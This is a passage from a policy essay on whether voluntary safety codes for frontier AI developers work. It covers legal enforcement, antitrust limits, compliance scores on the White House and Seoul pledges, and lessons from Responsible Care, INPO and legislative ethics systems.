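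Courts have not been sympathetic to investors who rely on codes of conduct. Hewlett-Packard's chief executive resigned in 2010 after breaching the company's ethics code, and shareholders argued that the company had misled them by promoting the code. In 2017 the federal appeals court that covers California rejected the claim because such codes are aspirational and don't promise that everyone obeys them. A lawyer could try to argue that a statement such as "outside biologists tested this model for 20 days" is different because it is either true or false. That distinction seems sound, but it gives companies a reason to word their commitments vaguely. An investor would probably struggle to sue over the White House Accord's cautious "should", for example.

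Injured people can sue a company for negligence even if it made no false statement. They have to show that the company owed them reasonable care, failed to take it and thereby caused their injury. They could use a voluntary code as evidence of what reasonable care is, but common practice in the industry doesn't settle the question. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a federal appeals court held a tugboat company liable for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios, although few tug owners supplied them. A developer therefore couldn't defend itself merely by showing that its competitors also gave testers only five days.

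Causation would be harder to prove. Someone injured by the virus in the example would have to show that 15 more days of testing would probably have revealed the danger, and that the developer would then have fixed the model or held it back. If nobody ran those tests, there may be little evidence either way.

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 for negligence, which California did not plead, as well as deception, strict liability, misrepresentation and public nuisance. The suit also names Altman personally, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). In 2025, the parents of a teenager who died by suicide sued OpenAI for negligence and under California's Unfair Competition Law, according to Hendrix (2025), in *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*. Eight more states filed coordinated suits in October, which Bernard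 and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, compare to earlier claims against Meta. These cases mainly concern ChatGPT's effects on its users, so the rulings may do little to clarify a developer's liability for skipping an outside test.

### Punishment by competitors

The developers could in theory enforce a code on one another. Nvidia, which signed the White House Accord, sells chips to other signatories, and a company cut off from that supply for refusing an audit might lose far more than $500 million. But antitrust law treats agreements among companies much more strictly than decisions a company makes alone.

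A lawsuit filed in federal court in California on 18 September 2026 shows the difficulty. Four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on behalf of subscribers nationwide. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. The subscribers say this was an illegal agreement that would make their subscriptions less valuable, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

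The subscribers accept that any company may slow down on its own for safety reasons. They also do not oppose companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They object to companies that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws'*.

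The evidence of an agreement looks thin. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the US Supreme Court held that parallel behaviour alone isn't enough to support an antitrust conspiracy claim, and public approval of an essay adds only a little to that. An explicit pact to punish companies that refuse audits would be much easier to prove.

A code's good intentions might not protect it from antitrust law. In 1978 a professional society of engineers defended the ban on competitive bidding in its ethics code by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Supreme Court refused to accept this as a reason for restricting competition. The Court was more lenient about expulsion in 1985, when it held that a buyers' cooperative had not automatically broken the law by expelling a member. The expelled member first had to show that the cooperative had market power or controlled something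 the member needed to compete. A standards body could therefore probably expel a developer that refused audits, as long as the developer could still do business without belonging to the body, but a joint refusal to sell the developer chips would be far riskier.

Evaluators have the same problem when they try to improve their bargaining position. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against Washington lawyers who had jointly refused new cases for poor defendants until the city raised their fees. Evaluators who agreed to boycott any developer offering less than 20 days could argue that they wanted better tests, not more money, but no court has accepted that argument for AI. They would be safer if each adopted AEF-1 and decided independently which work to accept.

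Amodei foresaw the objection and asked in the essay for a narrow government waiver for some safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work to give the public more confidence. OpenAI can publish its own audit terms without a waiver, but an agreement with its rivals to cut off a company that refuses audits would be much harder to defend without one.

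## Whether voluntary codes change behaviour

A company can keep a promise for its own reasons, so weak penalties don't prove that companies ignore a code. To find out what a code achieves, researchers have to establish whether companies did what they promised and whether they would have done it anyway. If the developer in the virus example has always given biologists ten days with each new model, it can sign a pledge to do so and comply fully without changing its behaviour. Studies of AI companies have so far dealt mostly with compliance. Older industries offer better evidence on cause and effect, though it is far from conclusive.

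### Scores on the White House pledges

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the fifteen companies that made the 2023 commitments, plus Apple, which joined in July 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the wording of the pledges. On outside reporting of flaws, for example, they asked whether a company had set up bounties, contests or prizes, and whether its bounty programme covered AI systems. A company earned a point for each question if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that the answer was yes. Two researchers independently scored every company. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (about 76%) and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

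The 16 companies averaged 52%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The scores printed for Anthropic, Google and Microsoft don't fit the paper's group averages, so their exact positions are uncertain. But the six members of the Frontier Model Forum clearly scored higher, averaging 74% against 39% for the other ten companies.

Only Anthropic and OpenAI documented red-teaming tests for every risk the pledge lists. Companies scored an average of 34% on outside reporting of flaws, and eight scored zero. Scores were even lower for the security of model weights, the files that contain a trained model, with an average of 17% and eleven companies at zero.

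The low score on flaw reporting is more damaging than the one on security. A company may protect its weights well and have good reason not to disclose how. But a bounty programme is of little use if outsiders haven't heard of it, so a zero for bounties probably means the company had no suitable programme.

Some scores were too generous. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated audio and images, partly because companies that made neither could earn the points without doing anything. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for any adequate step, even if the company did something else that worked against it. Meta, for instance, got a point for working with child-protection groups, even though encryption on its platform prevents the detection of some child abuse.

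The scores also can't show whether the pledges changed anything, because nobody scored the same companies before July 2023. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September averaged about 43%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the first group's existing business better.

### Outside testing before release

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) tracks whether outsiders test each company's flagship model before its release. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, collected public documents up to 3 June 2026 and sent nine companies a survey, which five answered. The table compares the results with those the institute published for eight companies in late 2025.

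| Company | Outside testers, late 2025 | Outside testers, mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | UK AISI and Apollo | UK AISI |
| OpenAI | Nine named organisations | Five named organisations and other red-teamers |
| Google DeepMind | Unnamed organisations | Apollo, Dreadnode and Vaultis |
| Meta | None mentioned | Eight named organisations |
| xAI | Unnamed organisations | None specified |
| Z.ai | An academy under a Chinese ministry | None, according to the company |
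| DeepSeek and Alibaba | None mentioned | None mentioned |
| Mistral | Not in the index | None mentioned |

Among the eight companies in both editions, the number reporting outside tests fell from five to four. Meta started reporting them, while xAI and Z.ai stopped. xAI had disclosed its earlier tests only in the institute's survey, which it didn't answer in 2026, so it may have continued testing without disclosing it. Z.ai answered the survey and said it had commissioned no such tests.

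Companies that used outside testers didn't necessarily give them more time. Google DeepMind's longest period of access fell from 3–5 weeks to 2–3 weeks. OpenAI's stayed at 2–3 weeks, and in both editions its outside tests finished only after its own staff had started using the model widely. Tests on that schedule can still protect the public, but they come too late to prevent an accident inside the company.

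None of the nine companies mentioned an independent review of its own tests for dangerous capabilities, the closest item in the index to an audit. The index is based on one flagship model per company, so this count leaves out wider work such as METR's review of an Anthropic risk report. The count also predates the embedded evaluators who started at Anthropic and OpenAI in the autumn.

Five of the nine companies had bug bounties, which appears to be an improvement on the White House scores. But xAI's programme excluded the behaviour of its models, and Meta's covered only privacy and security problems. Anthropic offered up to $35,000 for a jailbreak that worked across its safeguards, while OpenAI offered $25,000 in a two-month programme on biological risks. Both required participants to sign secrecy agreements.

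The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies report and has to assume they are telling the truth. Its letter grades warrant more caution than the underlying facts, because seven experts awarded them without fixed weights. The overall grades also depend partly on whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence, a political position that reveals little about how the company tests its models.

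### Who kept the Seoul commitments

Of the promises companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit, publishing a safety framework is the easiest to check. Sixteen companies signed at first, and others joined later, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The Midas Project (2025) examined the original sixteen nine months after the summit and found that most had not fully kept the pledge. METR's undated list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, shows that 11 of the eventual 20 signatories had published a framework, seven had not, and IBM and Samsung had published something narrower. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reported that eight of the 20 still had no framework in November 2025.

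Two years after the summit, some well-known signatories had still not complied. Seven of the nine companies in the 2026 index had signed the commitments, but two of those seven, Mistral and Z.ai, had not published a framework.

Stelling and colleagues assessed twelve AI safety frameworks on 65 criteria and found many of the promises so vague that outsiders could hardly determine whether a company had kept them. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) proposes that companies hire outsiders to check whether they comply, which Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had already promised to do. Such checks were still rare when the *International AI Safety Report 2026* came out in February 2026, partly because no standard audit existed.

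A company can also stay compliant by promising less. The index's reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it. The companies have a reason to make a pause depend on what competitors do, since stopping alone could give a less careful rival the lead. But a score that compares a company only with its current policy would miss the change, so a fair measurement has to keep earlier promises on record.

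### Why joining a code proves little

In the 2026 index, four of the seven companies that had signed the Seoul commitments reported outside tests, and neither of the two non-signatories did. But the four include some of the richest American developers, while the non-signatories, DeepSeek and Alibaba, are Chinese companies that work under different rules, so the two groups might have differed just as much without the Seoul summit.

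This is the selection problem. Companies choose whether to join a code, so members may differ from non-members before the code has any effect. Suppose members give outside testers an average of 12 days and non-members give 4. The code seems to be worth 8 days. But if members already gave 11 days before joining, and non-members gave 4 then too, the code can explain only one extra day:

(12 − 11) − (4 − 4) = 1

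Even the extra day of testing may have another cause. A company might appoint a new head of safety who signs the code but would have lengthened the tests without it.

Selection can also make a good code look useless. Companies with bad records have the most to gain from a respectable label, so they may be eager to join, and their results will look poor even if the code improves those results. Researchers can avoid both errors by choosing at random who follows the new rules, as the economists did with the auditors in Gujarat. Nobody has done this for membership of an AI code.

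Comparing a whole industry before and after a code has a similar weakness. Nash found that the environmental codes of American trade associations appeared in industries the public regarded as untrustworthy or inherently unsafe. Public anger can produce a code and also push companies to improve for other reasons, such as fear of new laws.

### Responsible Care

A disaster at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, and the share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In October 1989 the industry's main American trade association responded with a code called Responsible Care, which all its members had to adopt.

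The code contained more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. Each company chose its own targets, assessed its own progress and sent the results to the association. No outsider had to check them. The association could expel companies that persistently ignored the code, but had expelled none by the end of the 1990s.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care program cut their pollution faster than other chemical companies. They used the toxic emissions reports that factories must file with the US government, covering 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. The number of these companies in the program grew from 130 in 1990 to 160 in 1996.

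A simple total of emissions would have been misleading, because some chemicals are much more dangerous than others and big plants emit more than small ones. King and Lenox therefore weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted for 5,000 times as much as a pound of rubbing alcohol. For each plant, they then estimated the emissions they would expect from its size and line of business in that year, and subtracted this figure from what the plant emitted:

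relative emissions = actual emissions − expected emissions

Suppose a paint factory emits 130 units when similar factories would emit 100, so its relative emissions are 30. The next year it emits 115, but similar factories would emit only 80. The factory has become cleaner, but its relative emissions have risen to 35 because similar factories improved faster.

Companies that joined Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary code, were larger and better known than other chemical companies, and dirtier than others in the same lines of business. From 1990 to 1996, members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. Members kept improving at about the same rate as before the code, while the rest of the industry sped up. The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the study period, so that figure alone could have made Responsible Care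 look like a great success.

It is less certain that the code made its members worse. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the slower improvement was no longer statistically significant. However, this test relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it could easily have missed a real effect. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than non-members, which would have made them look dirtier. The study measured only emissions, although the code also covered matters such as accidents and transport. The safest reading is that the code did not noticeably speed up its members' progress on pollution.

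King and Lenox suggest another possibility, that the code drew attention to the companies outside it. If so, Responsible Care may have helped reduce air pollution by putting pressure on non-members, although this was not what its members had promised.

The association later made the programme stricter. An industry representative said in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that the association had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme that third parties would verify. Basta, in the trade magazine *Chemical Processing*, praised the programme's mandatory compliance and auditing. King wrote in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that a federal report credited his and Lenox's research with helping the programme achieve its promise. These signs are encouraging, but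 they aren't measurements of pollution. King and Lenox's data end in 1996, so their results apply to the programme without outside certification and can't show how well the later version worked.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

American nuclear companies built a much more demanding system. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company that operates a nuclear plant in the United States has belonged to it since. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) describes how it deals with a plant:

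1. INPO staff and experienced people from other power companies inspect the plant. They use standards that often go beyond the legal requirements.
2. INPO gives the company a written report and a numerical rating, and follows up to make sure that it fixes any problems.
3. INPO keeps the report from the public, but lets the industry's collective insurer read it and look for anything that might make the plant uninsurable.
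4. If the company doesn't respond, INPO takes the matter to its chief executive and then to its board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the company's membership, which would make insurance harder to get. By 2007 it had never needed to.

Rees adds in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that INPO showed the ratings to the companies' chief executives at private meetings. An executive with a poor rating had to face peers who knew that another accident could ruin them all. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) likewise attributed INPO's success to the involvement of top executives and harsh but private reviews, rather than to federal authority, fines or public embarrassment.

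The federal regulator still mattered. King and Lenox quote Rees, who called the Nuclear Regulatory Commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO had twice passed its assessment of a member to the Commission, which made its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown. Executives may have responded so readily to their colleagues because they knew the Commission could step in if they didn't.

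The industry's results improved. In the early 1980s, a typical plant produced 63% of the electricity it could have produced at full power, and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median plant produced more than 91%, and most plants had no automatic shutdowns. Radiation doses and workplace accident rates had both fallen to a seventh of their earlier levels.

It is much harder to show how much of this INPO caused. The figures come from INPO, and there is no comparison group because every operator was a member. The regulator was also active throughout the period, and operators gained nearly thirty years of experience. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place gives the power companies' own teams most of the credit and describes INPO as one of several organisations that helped. The output figure also mainly measures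 reliability, and a plant can run at full power for months while a dangerous fault develops.

The lid of the reactor vessel at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had deteriorated badly before the problem was discovered in 2002, even though the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) had been inspecting the plant for about two decades. INPO later attributed the incident partly to a poor safety culture, told every plant to learn from it and checked that they did. The incident shows that a plant can neglect safety even under one of the most demanding industry codes.

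### Which features go with better results

The White House Accord has some features of both codes:

| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | About 180 chemical companies | All US nuclear operators, 27 members in 2007 | Six AI and chip companies |
| Who checks | Each company checks itself | INPO staff and people from other operators | An outsider whom the company hires |
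| Pressure on a poor performer | Offers of help and gentle persuasion | Appeals to the board, possible loss of insurance | None specified |
| Regulator's part | No role in checking the code | Can inspect and shut a plant | No role in checking the Accord |

According to King's article for the Tuck School, effective programmes tend to use pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation to discipline members. They also tend to check compliance clearly and impartially, often through third parties, and to give members a forum for revising the rules. INPO fits this description well, but Responsible Care in the 1990s mostly lacked outside checks and discipline.

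Checks and discipline can keep careless members from using a code only for its good name, but they don't stop companies outside the code from benefiting from the industry's better reputation. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, counts this free riding among the challenges to self-regulation. INPO avoided this problem because every operator joined.

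Frontier developers resemble nuclear operators in some ways. There are few of them, and a disaster at one could bring strict regulation for all. But King and Lenox note that government regulation limited economic competition among nuclear companies, while AI developers compete fiercely. INPO depends on companies lending one another engineers (more than 600 in 2006) and trusting those engineers not to exploit what they learn. OpenAI seems unlikely to let Google's engineers inspect its unreleased models on those terms. An AI version would probably need independent inspectors, who would have less recent experience building such models.

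Two industries are too few to support a general rule about voluntary codes. Responsible Care and INPO differ in every row of the table, so we can't tell which difference mattered most, and INPO's own contribution is uncertain. Still, both the comparison and the Gujarat experiment make it unwise to assume that a code will work without checks or penalties.

AI companies could make their own codes easier to assess. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, explaining what they did and whether the commitment led them to change anything. The report would be more useful if the company had recorded, before signing, how long outsiders spent with each model, what they could see and whether they could publish. Companies could also draw lots to decide whose audits start first, so that researchers could compare the early group with the late one.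 But the Accord has only six companies, so this comparison would reveal only a very large effect.

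## What legislatures' codes for their own conduct show

Government regulators oversaw the chemical and nuclear companies that wrote codes for themselves. No regulator oversees a legislature, so legislators' own codes are a harder test of whether people can police their own conduct. The US Congress and the British Parliament have tried to police themselves for decades and have changed their methods several times, usually after a scandal.

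### Why legislatures police themselves

The US Constitution lets each house of Congress set its own procedures, punish its members for disorderly behaviour and expel them by a two-thirds vote. The Congressional Research Service's *House Committee on Ethics* (2025) describes this authority as belonging solely to each house. In Britain, the Bill of Rights of 1689 bars courts from questioning proceedings in Parliament, and the House of Commons also disciplines its own members.

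The main defence of this arrangement is that it protects legislators from the rest of the government. In 1642 Charles I entered the House of Commons with armed men to arrest five members who had opposed him. A president with the power to discipline members of Congress could do much the same more easily. The concern remains. *Pirro Urges House Ethics Cmte. To Refer Crime Claims To DOJ* (Bublé, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Jeanine Pirro, the chief federal prosecutor in Washington, told the House ethics committee to involve her office in cases of criminal misconduct. Prosecutors have a legitimate interest in crimes, but Pirro answers to the president, so members of the other party might reasonably hesitate to send her their colleagues' files.

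Legislatures discipline their own members, but courts still try legislators for crimes such as bribery and fraud. Legislatures' codes mainly cover conduct that is legal for most people, such as accepting a gift, or that no court supervises, such as bullying a witness at a hearing.

### Fair procedure in congressional investigations

Like an auditor, a congressional investigating committee asks for documents, questions people, hears some evidence in private and can ruin a reputation with its report. In the early 1950s Senator Joseph McCarthy used committee hearings to accuse witnesses of Communist ties, sometimes with no other senator in the room.

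In May 1954 nineteen senators proposed a code of fair procedure and a special Senate committee to hear complaints about violations. JTA's *Jewish Congress Urges Check on Abuses by Congressional Probes* reports that Will Maslow of the American Jewish Congress told the Senate no such code would work without sanctions. He wanted witnesses to be free to stop testifying if a committee harmed them by breaking the code. President Eisenhower left the problem to Congress, and The New Republic's *Controlling McCarthy* quotes Senator William Jenner's response: "Everybody gets fair play before my Committee."

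The Senate didn't adopt the code. That December, it censured McCarthy for his treatment of other senators. The U.S. Senate's *S. Res. 301* (1954) faulted him for failing to cooperate with a Senate subcommittee, but the Senate dropped a proposed charge about his abuse of a witness, General Ralph Zwicker.

The House went further on 23 March 1955, when it adopted minimum rules for all its investigating committees. *Deschler's Precedents*, the official collection of House procedure, reprints the rules and the debate. Howard Smith, who brought the resolution to the floor, hoped it would spare committees some of the criticism they had been getting.

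| What the 1955 code gave witnesses | Who could limit it |
|---|---|
| At least two members had to be present to take testimony | Nobody, though a committee could require more |
| The chairman had to announce the subject | The chairman, who could describe it in broad terms |
| A lawyer could advise the witness on constitutional rights | The chairman, who could exclude a lawyer for misconduct |
| The committee had to hear defamatory evidence in private, and the person concerned could appear and request other witnesses | The committee, which decided whether the evidence might defame anyone |
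| Testimony from a private session stayed secret | The committee, which could agree to release it |
| The witness could submit a written statement | The committee, which could refuse it |
| The witness could buy a transcript | The committee, if the session was private |

The right-hand column explains most of the criticism. Hugh Scott, who had led work on a rival code the year before, listed ten weaknesses. A witness could not cross-examine an accuser and had no right to even 24 hours' notice. A committee could publish a report defaming someone without hearing from them first. Scott also objected that the code had no provision for enforcement.

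The history of the two-member rule goes back to 1949, when the Supreme Court overturned a perjury conviction because prosecutors couldn't prove that enough committee members were present when the witness lied. The Senate responded by allowing its committees to take testimony with only one member present. When a court starts enforcing a body's rules, the body can adopt easier ones. If a court held an AI developer to a promise of 20 days' access for testers, the developer could promise them only five days with its next model.

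Kenneth Keating, a New York congressman who had chaired such hearings, opposed the two-member minimum because he had found it almost impossible to record who was in the room at each moment. He preferred an earlier proposal to let one member take testimony unless the witness demanded two. That proposal was sensible because it let the witness, whom the rule was meant to protect, decide whether a second member was needed.

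The code did little else to protect witnesses. In 1966 the Speaker held that witnesses were primarily responsible for protecting their own rights, although their lawyers had no right to argue before the committee. The 1955 rules remain in the House's current rules, according to the *House Rules and Manual*. The Senate still relies heavily on each committee to write its own rules, and the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Rules in the 114th Congress* notes that committees can differ significantly as a result. Senate witnesses' protection therefore depends partly on which committee summons them, much as an outside tester's protection depends on which AI company made the model.

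### Yellin v. United States

One witness held a committee to its own rules, but he risked a year in prison to do it. In 1958 the House Committee on Un-American Activities summoned Edward Yellin, a steelworker in Gary, Indiana, whom it believed to be a Communist. The committee had adopted broader rules than the House required. Its Rule IV called for a private session first if a majority believed that public questioning might unjustly injure the witness's reputation.

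Four days before the hearing, Yellin's lawyer sent a telegram asking for a private session. The committee's staff director refused, though he had no authority to decide. At the hearing, the chairman, Francis Walter, cut the lawyer off when he tried to put the telegrams on the record. Yellin then refused to answer questions, mainly on free-speech grounds, and a federal court convicted him of contempt of Congress.

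At the trial, Walter testified that he had never seen the telegrams before that day. He also said the committee held private sessions to protect other people or national defence, and didn't mention protecting the witness.

In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Yellin v. United States* (1963), five justices voted to reverse the conviction and four dissented. Chief Justice Earl Warren reasoned as follows:

1. Most of the committee's rules protected witnesses, so a witness was the natural person to enforce them.
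2. The committee broke Rule IV twice. It ignored Yellin's reputation when it chose a public hearing, and it never considered his request.
3. Yellin had no other remedy. A court was very unlikely to stop the hearing, the Constitution barred him from suing for damages, and answering in public would have caused the harm he wanted to avoid.
4. He didn't lose this defence by giving other reasons at the hearing, because he only learned at the trial that the committee had broken its rule.

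The decision entitled Yellin only to proper consideration of his request for a private session, not to the session itself. In *United States v. Grumman* (1964), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found two other defendants not guilty, partly because of that decision.

Enforcing a code this way, however, was very risky for witnesses. Warren made clear that a witness who refused to testify because of an honest mistake about the rules would have no defence. The committee's rule could also be enforced only because Congress needed a court to punish Yellin. If he had answered in public and lost his job, the committee's breach of its rule would not have helped him.

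An AI company might be in a similar position if it sued the university biologist from the earlier example for breaking its terms of service. The biologist could point to the company's published disclosure policy, and a judge would probably ask whether the company had followed it. *Yellin* concerns a public body, so the biologist would need an argument from contract law or something similar. If the company closed the biologist's account instead, it wouldn't need a court, and the biologist wouldn't have the same chance to raise the policy as a defense.

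### Ethics codes in Congress

Congress's first general ethics code followed a scandal in the White House. In 1958 the House investigated allegations that Sherman Adams, Eisenhower's chief of staff, had accepted gifts from an industrialist whom a federal agency was investigating. Congress then adopted the Code of Ethics for Government Service, which a congressman had proposed seven years earlier. Congress passed it as a resolution, not a law, so it has never been legally binding. The House also had no permanent committee to apply it to members.

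Congress set up its ethics committees after scandals involving its own members and staff. The Senate created one in 1964 after allegations of corruption against Bobby Baker, a senior aide, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Select Committee on Ethics*. The House followed in 1967 after allegations that Adam Clayton Powell, a committee chairman, had misused his committee's funds. The House refused to seat Powell, but the Supreme Court later ruled that it had no right to exclude him. In 1968 the House made its committee permanent and adopted a code of conduct, with one member voting against. Each party has half the seats on both ethics committees, so neither can punish an opponent alone.

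This balance didn't prevent members from using ethics complaints to attack opponents. Newt Gingrich, a Republican, led the campaign against the Democratic Speaker Jim Wright, who resigned in 1989. Gingrich later became Speaker, and in 1997 the House reprimanded and fined him. That February, the House suspended new complaints for 65 days while a group of members reviewed the system. In September, it made complaints from the public much harder to file. Until then, outsiders could go to the committee directly if three members had refused to forward their complaint. Afterward, they needed a member to certify in writing that the complaint deserved consideration.

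House members stopped filing complaints against each other. *Ethics Truce Frays in House* (Babington and Morgan, 2004) described an unwritten seven-year truce, during which the committee stayed publicly silent on several press reports of misconduct. The committee's leaders replied that the truce had ended in 1997 and that they had made 18 informal inquiries since. But they conceded that members might be withholding legitimate complaints for fear of retaliation against their own party. The committee had closed most of the inquiries without telling the public, so outsiders could not judge how thorough they were.

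Chris Bell, a Democrat who had just lost his primary, broke the truce in June 2004. According to Roll Call's *Bell Goes on Attack* (2004), his 187-page complaint accused Tom DeLay, the Republican majority leader, of corruption. The ethics committee admonished DeLay, then rebuked Bell for exaggerating, as the Los Angeles Times' *Ethics Panel Scolds DeLay's Accuser* reported. In January 2005 the House changed its rules for handling and dismissing complaints, but reversed the changes in April.

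The committees often judged fairly once they had a case. Rosenson's *Beyond a "Partisan-Ethics-Wars" Interpretation of Congressional Ethics Investigations* examines the Wright, Gingrich and DeLay cases and finds bipartisan agreement as well as partisan motives. Between 1978 and 1992, when Democrats mostly controlled Congress, they held about two-thirds of the seats but received four-fifths of the punishments. The truce did harm earlier in the process, by keeping cases from reaching the committees.

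In 2008 the House created an outside office that could receive allegations from the public. Party leaders choose its board, which can't include current members of the House, federal employees or lobbyists. The board can start a review and send its findings to the ethics committee, but it can't punish anyone. It also can't issue subpoenas, so it depends on witnesses who are willing to talk. The House renamed the office the Office of Congressional Conduct in 2025. The Senate has no equivalent.

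The office also depends for its survival on the people it investigates, because the House has to renew it in each new Congress. In January 2017 House Republicans voted privately to put it under the ethics committee's control, but gave up the plan within a day after a public outcry. The idea came back in 2026. *Ethics reforms won't come easy on Capitol Hill after misconduct scandals* (Grayer, 2026) reported that Michael Guest, the committee's chairman, wanted authority over the office to avoid duplicating its work. He has a point about duplication, since the committee starts its own investigation after the office has finished. But the change would also give the committee control of the only part of the process it doesn't already run.

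Guest also wanted investigations to continue after a member leaves. Eric Swalwell and Tony Gonzales, both accused of sexual misconduct, resigned before the committee finished investigating them. Sheila Cherfilus-McCormick resigned shortly before the committee was due to recommend a punishment for violations it had already found.

In November 2026 the House Ethics Committee approved several changes to its rules, according to CBS News' *House Ethics Committee aims to speed up sexual misconduct investigations*. The chairman and the senior member from the other party can now issue subpoenas together without a full committee vote. The committee also committed to publishing any finding of sexual misconduct. These changes should speed up the committee's work, but none of the changes listed in the House Committee on Ethics' *Statement of the Committee on Ethics* (2026) would let it finish a case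 after a resignation.

### Thompson's argument against self-discipline

Dennis Thompson, a political theorist at Harvard, argues in *Overcoming the Conflict of Interest in Congressional Ethics* (2007) that a legislature judging its own member is a judge in its own cause, however honest the individuals on the committee are. He considers this a more basic problem than slow procedures.

This is partly because a senator who votes to punish a colleague may need that colleague's support for a bill next week. Where party loyalty is strong, members' dependence on one another can also lead them to attack innocent opponents.

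Legislators who judge their colleagues may also have done what those colleagues are accused of. Around 1990 the Senate investigated the Keating Five, five senators who had intervened with bank regulators on behalf of Charles Keating, a generous donor. One of their defences was that other senators did the same. Members of the ethics committee then had to explain how their own conduct differed.

Finally, legislators who judge their colleagues face pressure from the public. In the Keating case, one of the committee's leaders felt that voters wanted severe punishment. The committee avoided such pressure in a case against Senator Alfonse D'Amato by working in private, but its report was so brief that even well-informed readers would have struggled to learn what he had done.

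Some legislators would prefer to disclose their interests and let voters decide. Thompson cites a study of 81 House candidates accused of corruption between 1968 and 1978. They lost 6% to 11% of their expected vote, but more than 60% won re-election. Candidates accused of bribery lost about 12% and those accused of moral offences more than 20%, while those accused of conflicts of interest and campaign violations lost only about 1%. Voters often lacked the information to judge the charges, and they had other reasons to like a candidate. Criminal courts can't replace an ethics process either, because much of the conduct that harms a legislature isn't a crime.

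Thompson proposes a commission of seven citizens for each chamber. Each party's leader would appoint three, and those six would choose a chair from a list supplied by the ethics committee. The commission would investigate and publish its findings, but the chamber would still decide on punishment. This answers the constitutional argument for legislatures disciplining their own members quite well, because a legislature needs the final decision to protect its independence but doesn't have to collect all the evidence itself.

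He also asked former leading members of an ethics committee what an outsider could never understand about Congress, and only one could give a specific example. AI developers could give many more, because an outsider may need months to learn how a company trains and monitors its models. That is a good reason to give auditors time and technical staff rather than let the company judge itself.

### Self-regulation in the British Parliament

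Britain has moved closer to Thompson's model after a series of scandals. In 1994 the rules of the House of Commons required members to register their outside interests and forbade them to take bribes. The *Sunday Times* reported that two members had agreed to take £1,000 from an undercover reporter for asking a parliamentary question. *The Guardian* then alleged that a lobbyist had paid two others, Neil Hamilton and Tim Smith, to ask questions for the owner of Harrods, the London department store.

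The Commons judged the first pair itself and suspended both for short periods. Prime Minister John Major asked a committee under Lord Nolan, a senior judge, to examine standards more generally. Nolan's 1995 report recommended a code of conduct and an independent Parliamentary Commissioner for Standards, and the Commons adopted both. The Commissioner would investigate, a committee of members would consider the findings, and the whole House would vote on serious punishments. In 1997 the first Commissioner found compelling evidence that Hamilton, who had already lost his seat, had taken cash. Hamilton denied it.

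The second Commissioner, Elizabeth Filkin, investigated ministers and other prominent members. In 2001 the Commons authorities declined to renew her contract automatically and invited her to reapply for the job with shorter hours. She left, complaining of pressure from powerful members. The Commons later gave Commissioners a non-renewable term so that they would no longer need to please members to keep the job.

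Members' expenses had no such outside investigator. Members could claim the cost of a second home only if their parliamentary duties required it, and Commons staff checked the claims. In 2009 *The Daily Telegraph* obtained the records and published details of claims, including some for interest on mortgages already paid off. A retired civil servant reviewed the claims and told members to repay more than £1 million in total. Criminal courts sent several members to prison after the UK Supreme Court rejected the argument that only Parliament could judge such claims. Parliament also passed a law creating the Independent Parliamentary Standards Authority, which now sets members' pay and manages their expenses. The Commons lost much more control than Nolan had proposed, though it kept its power over members' other conduct.

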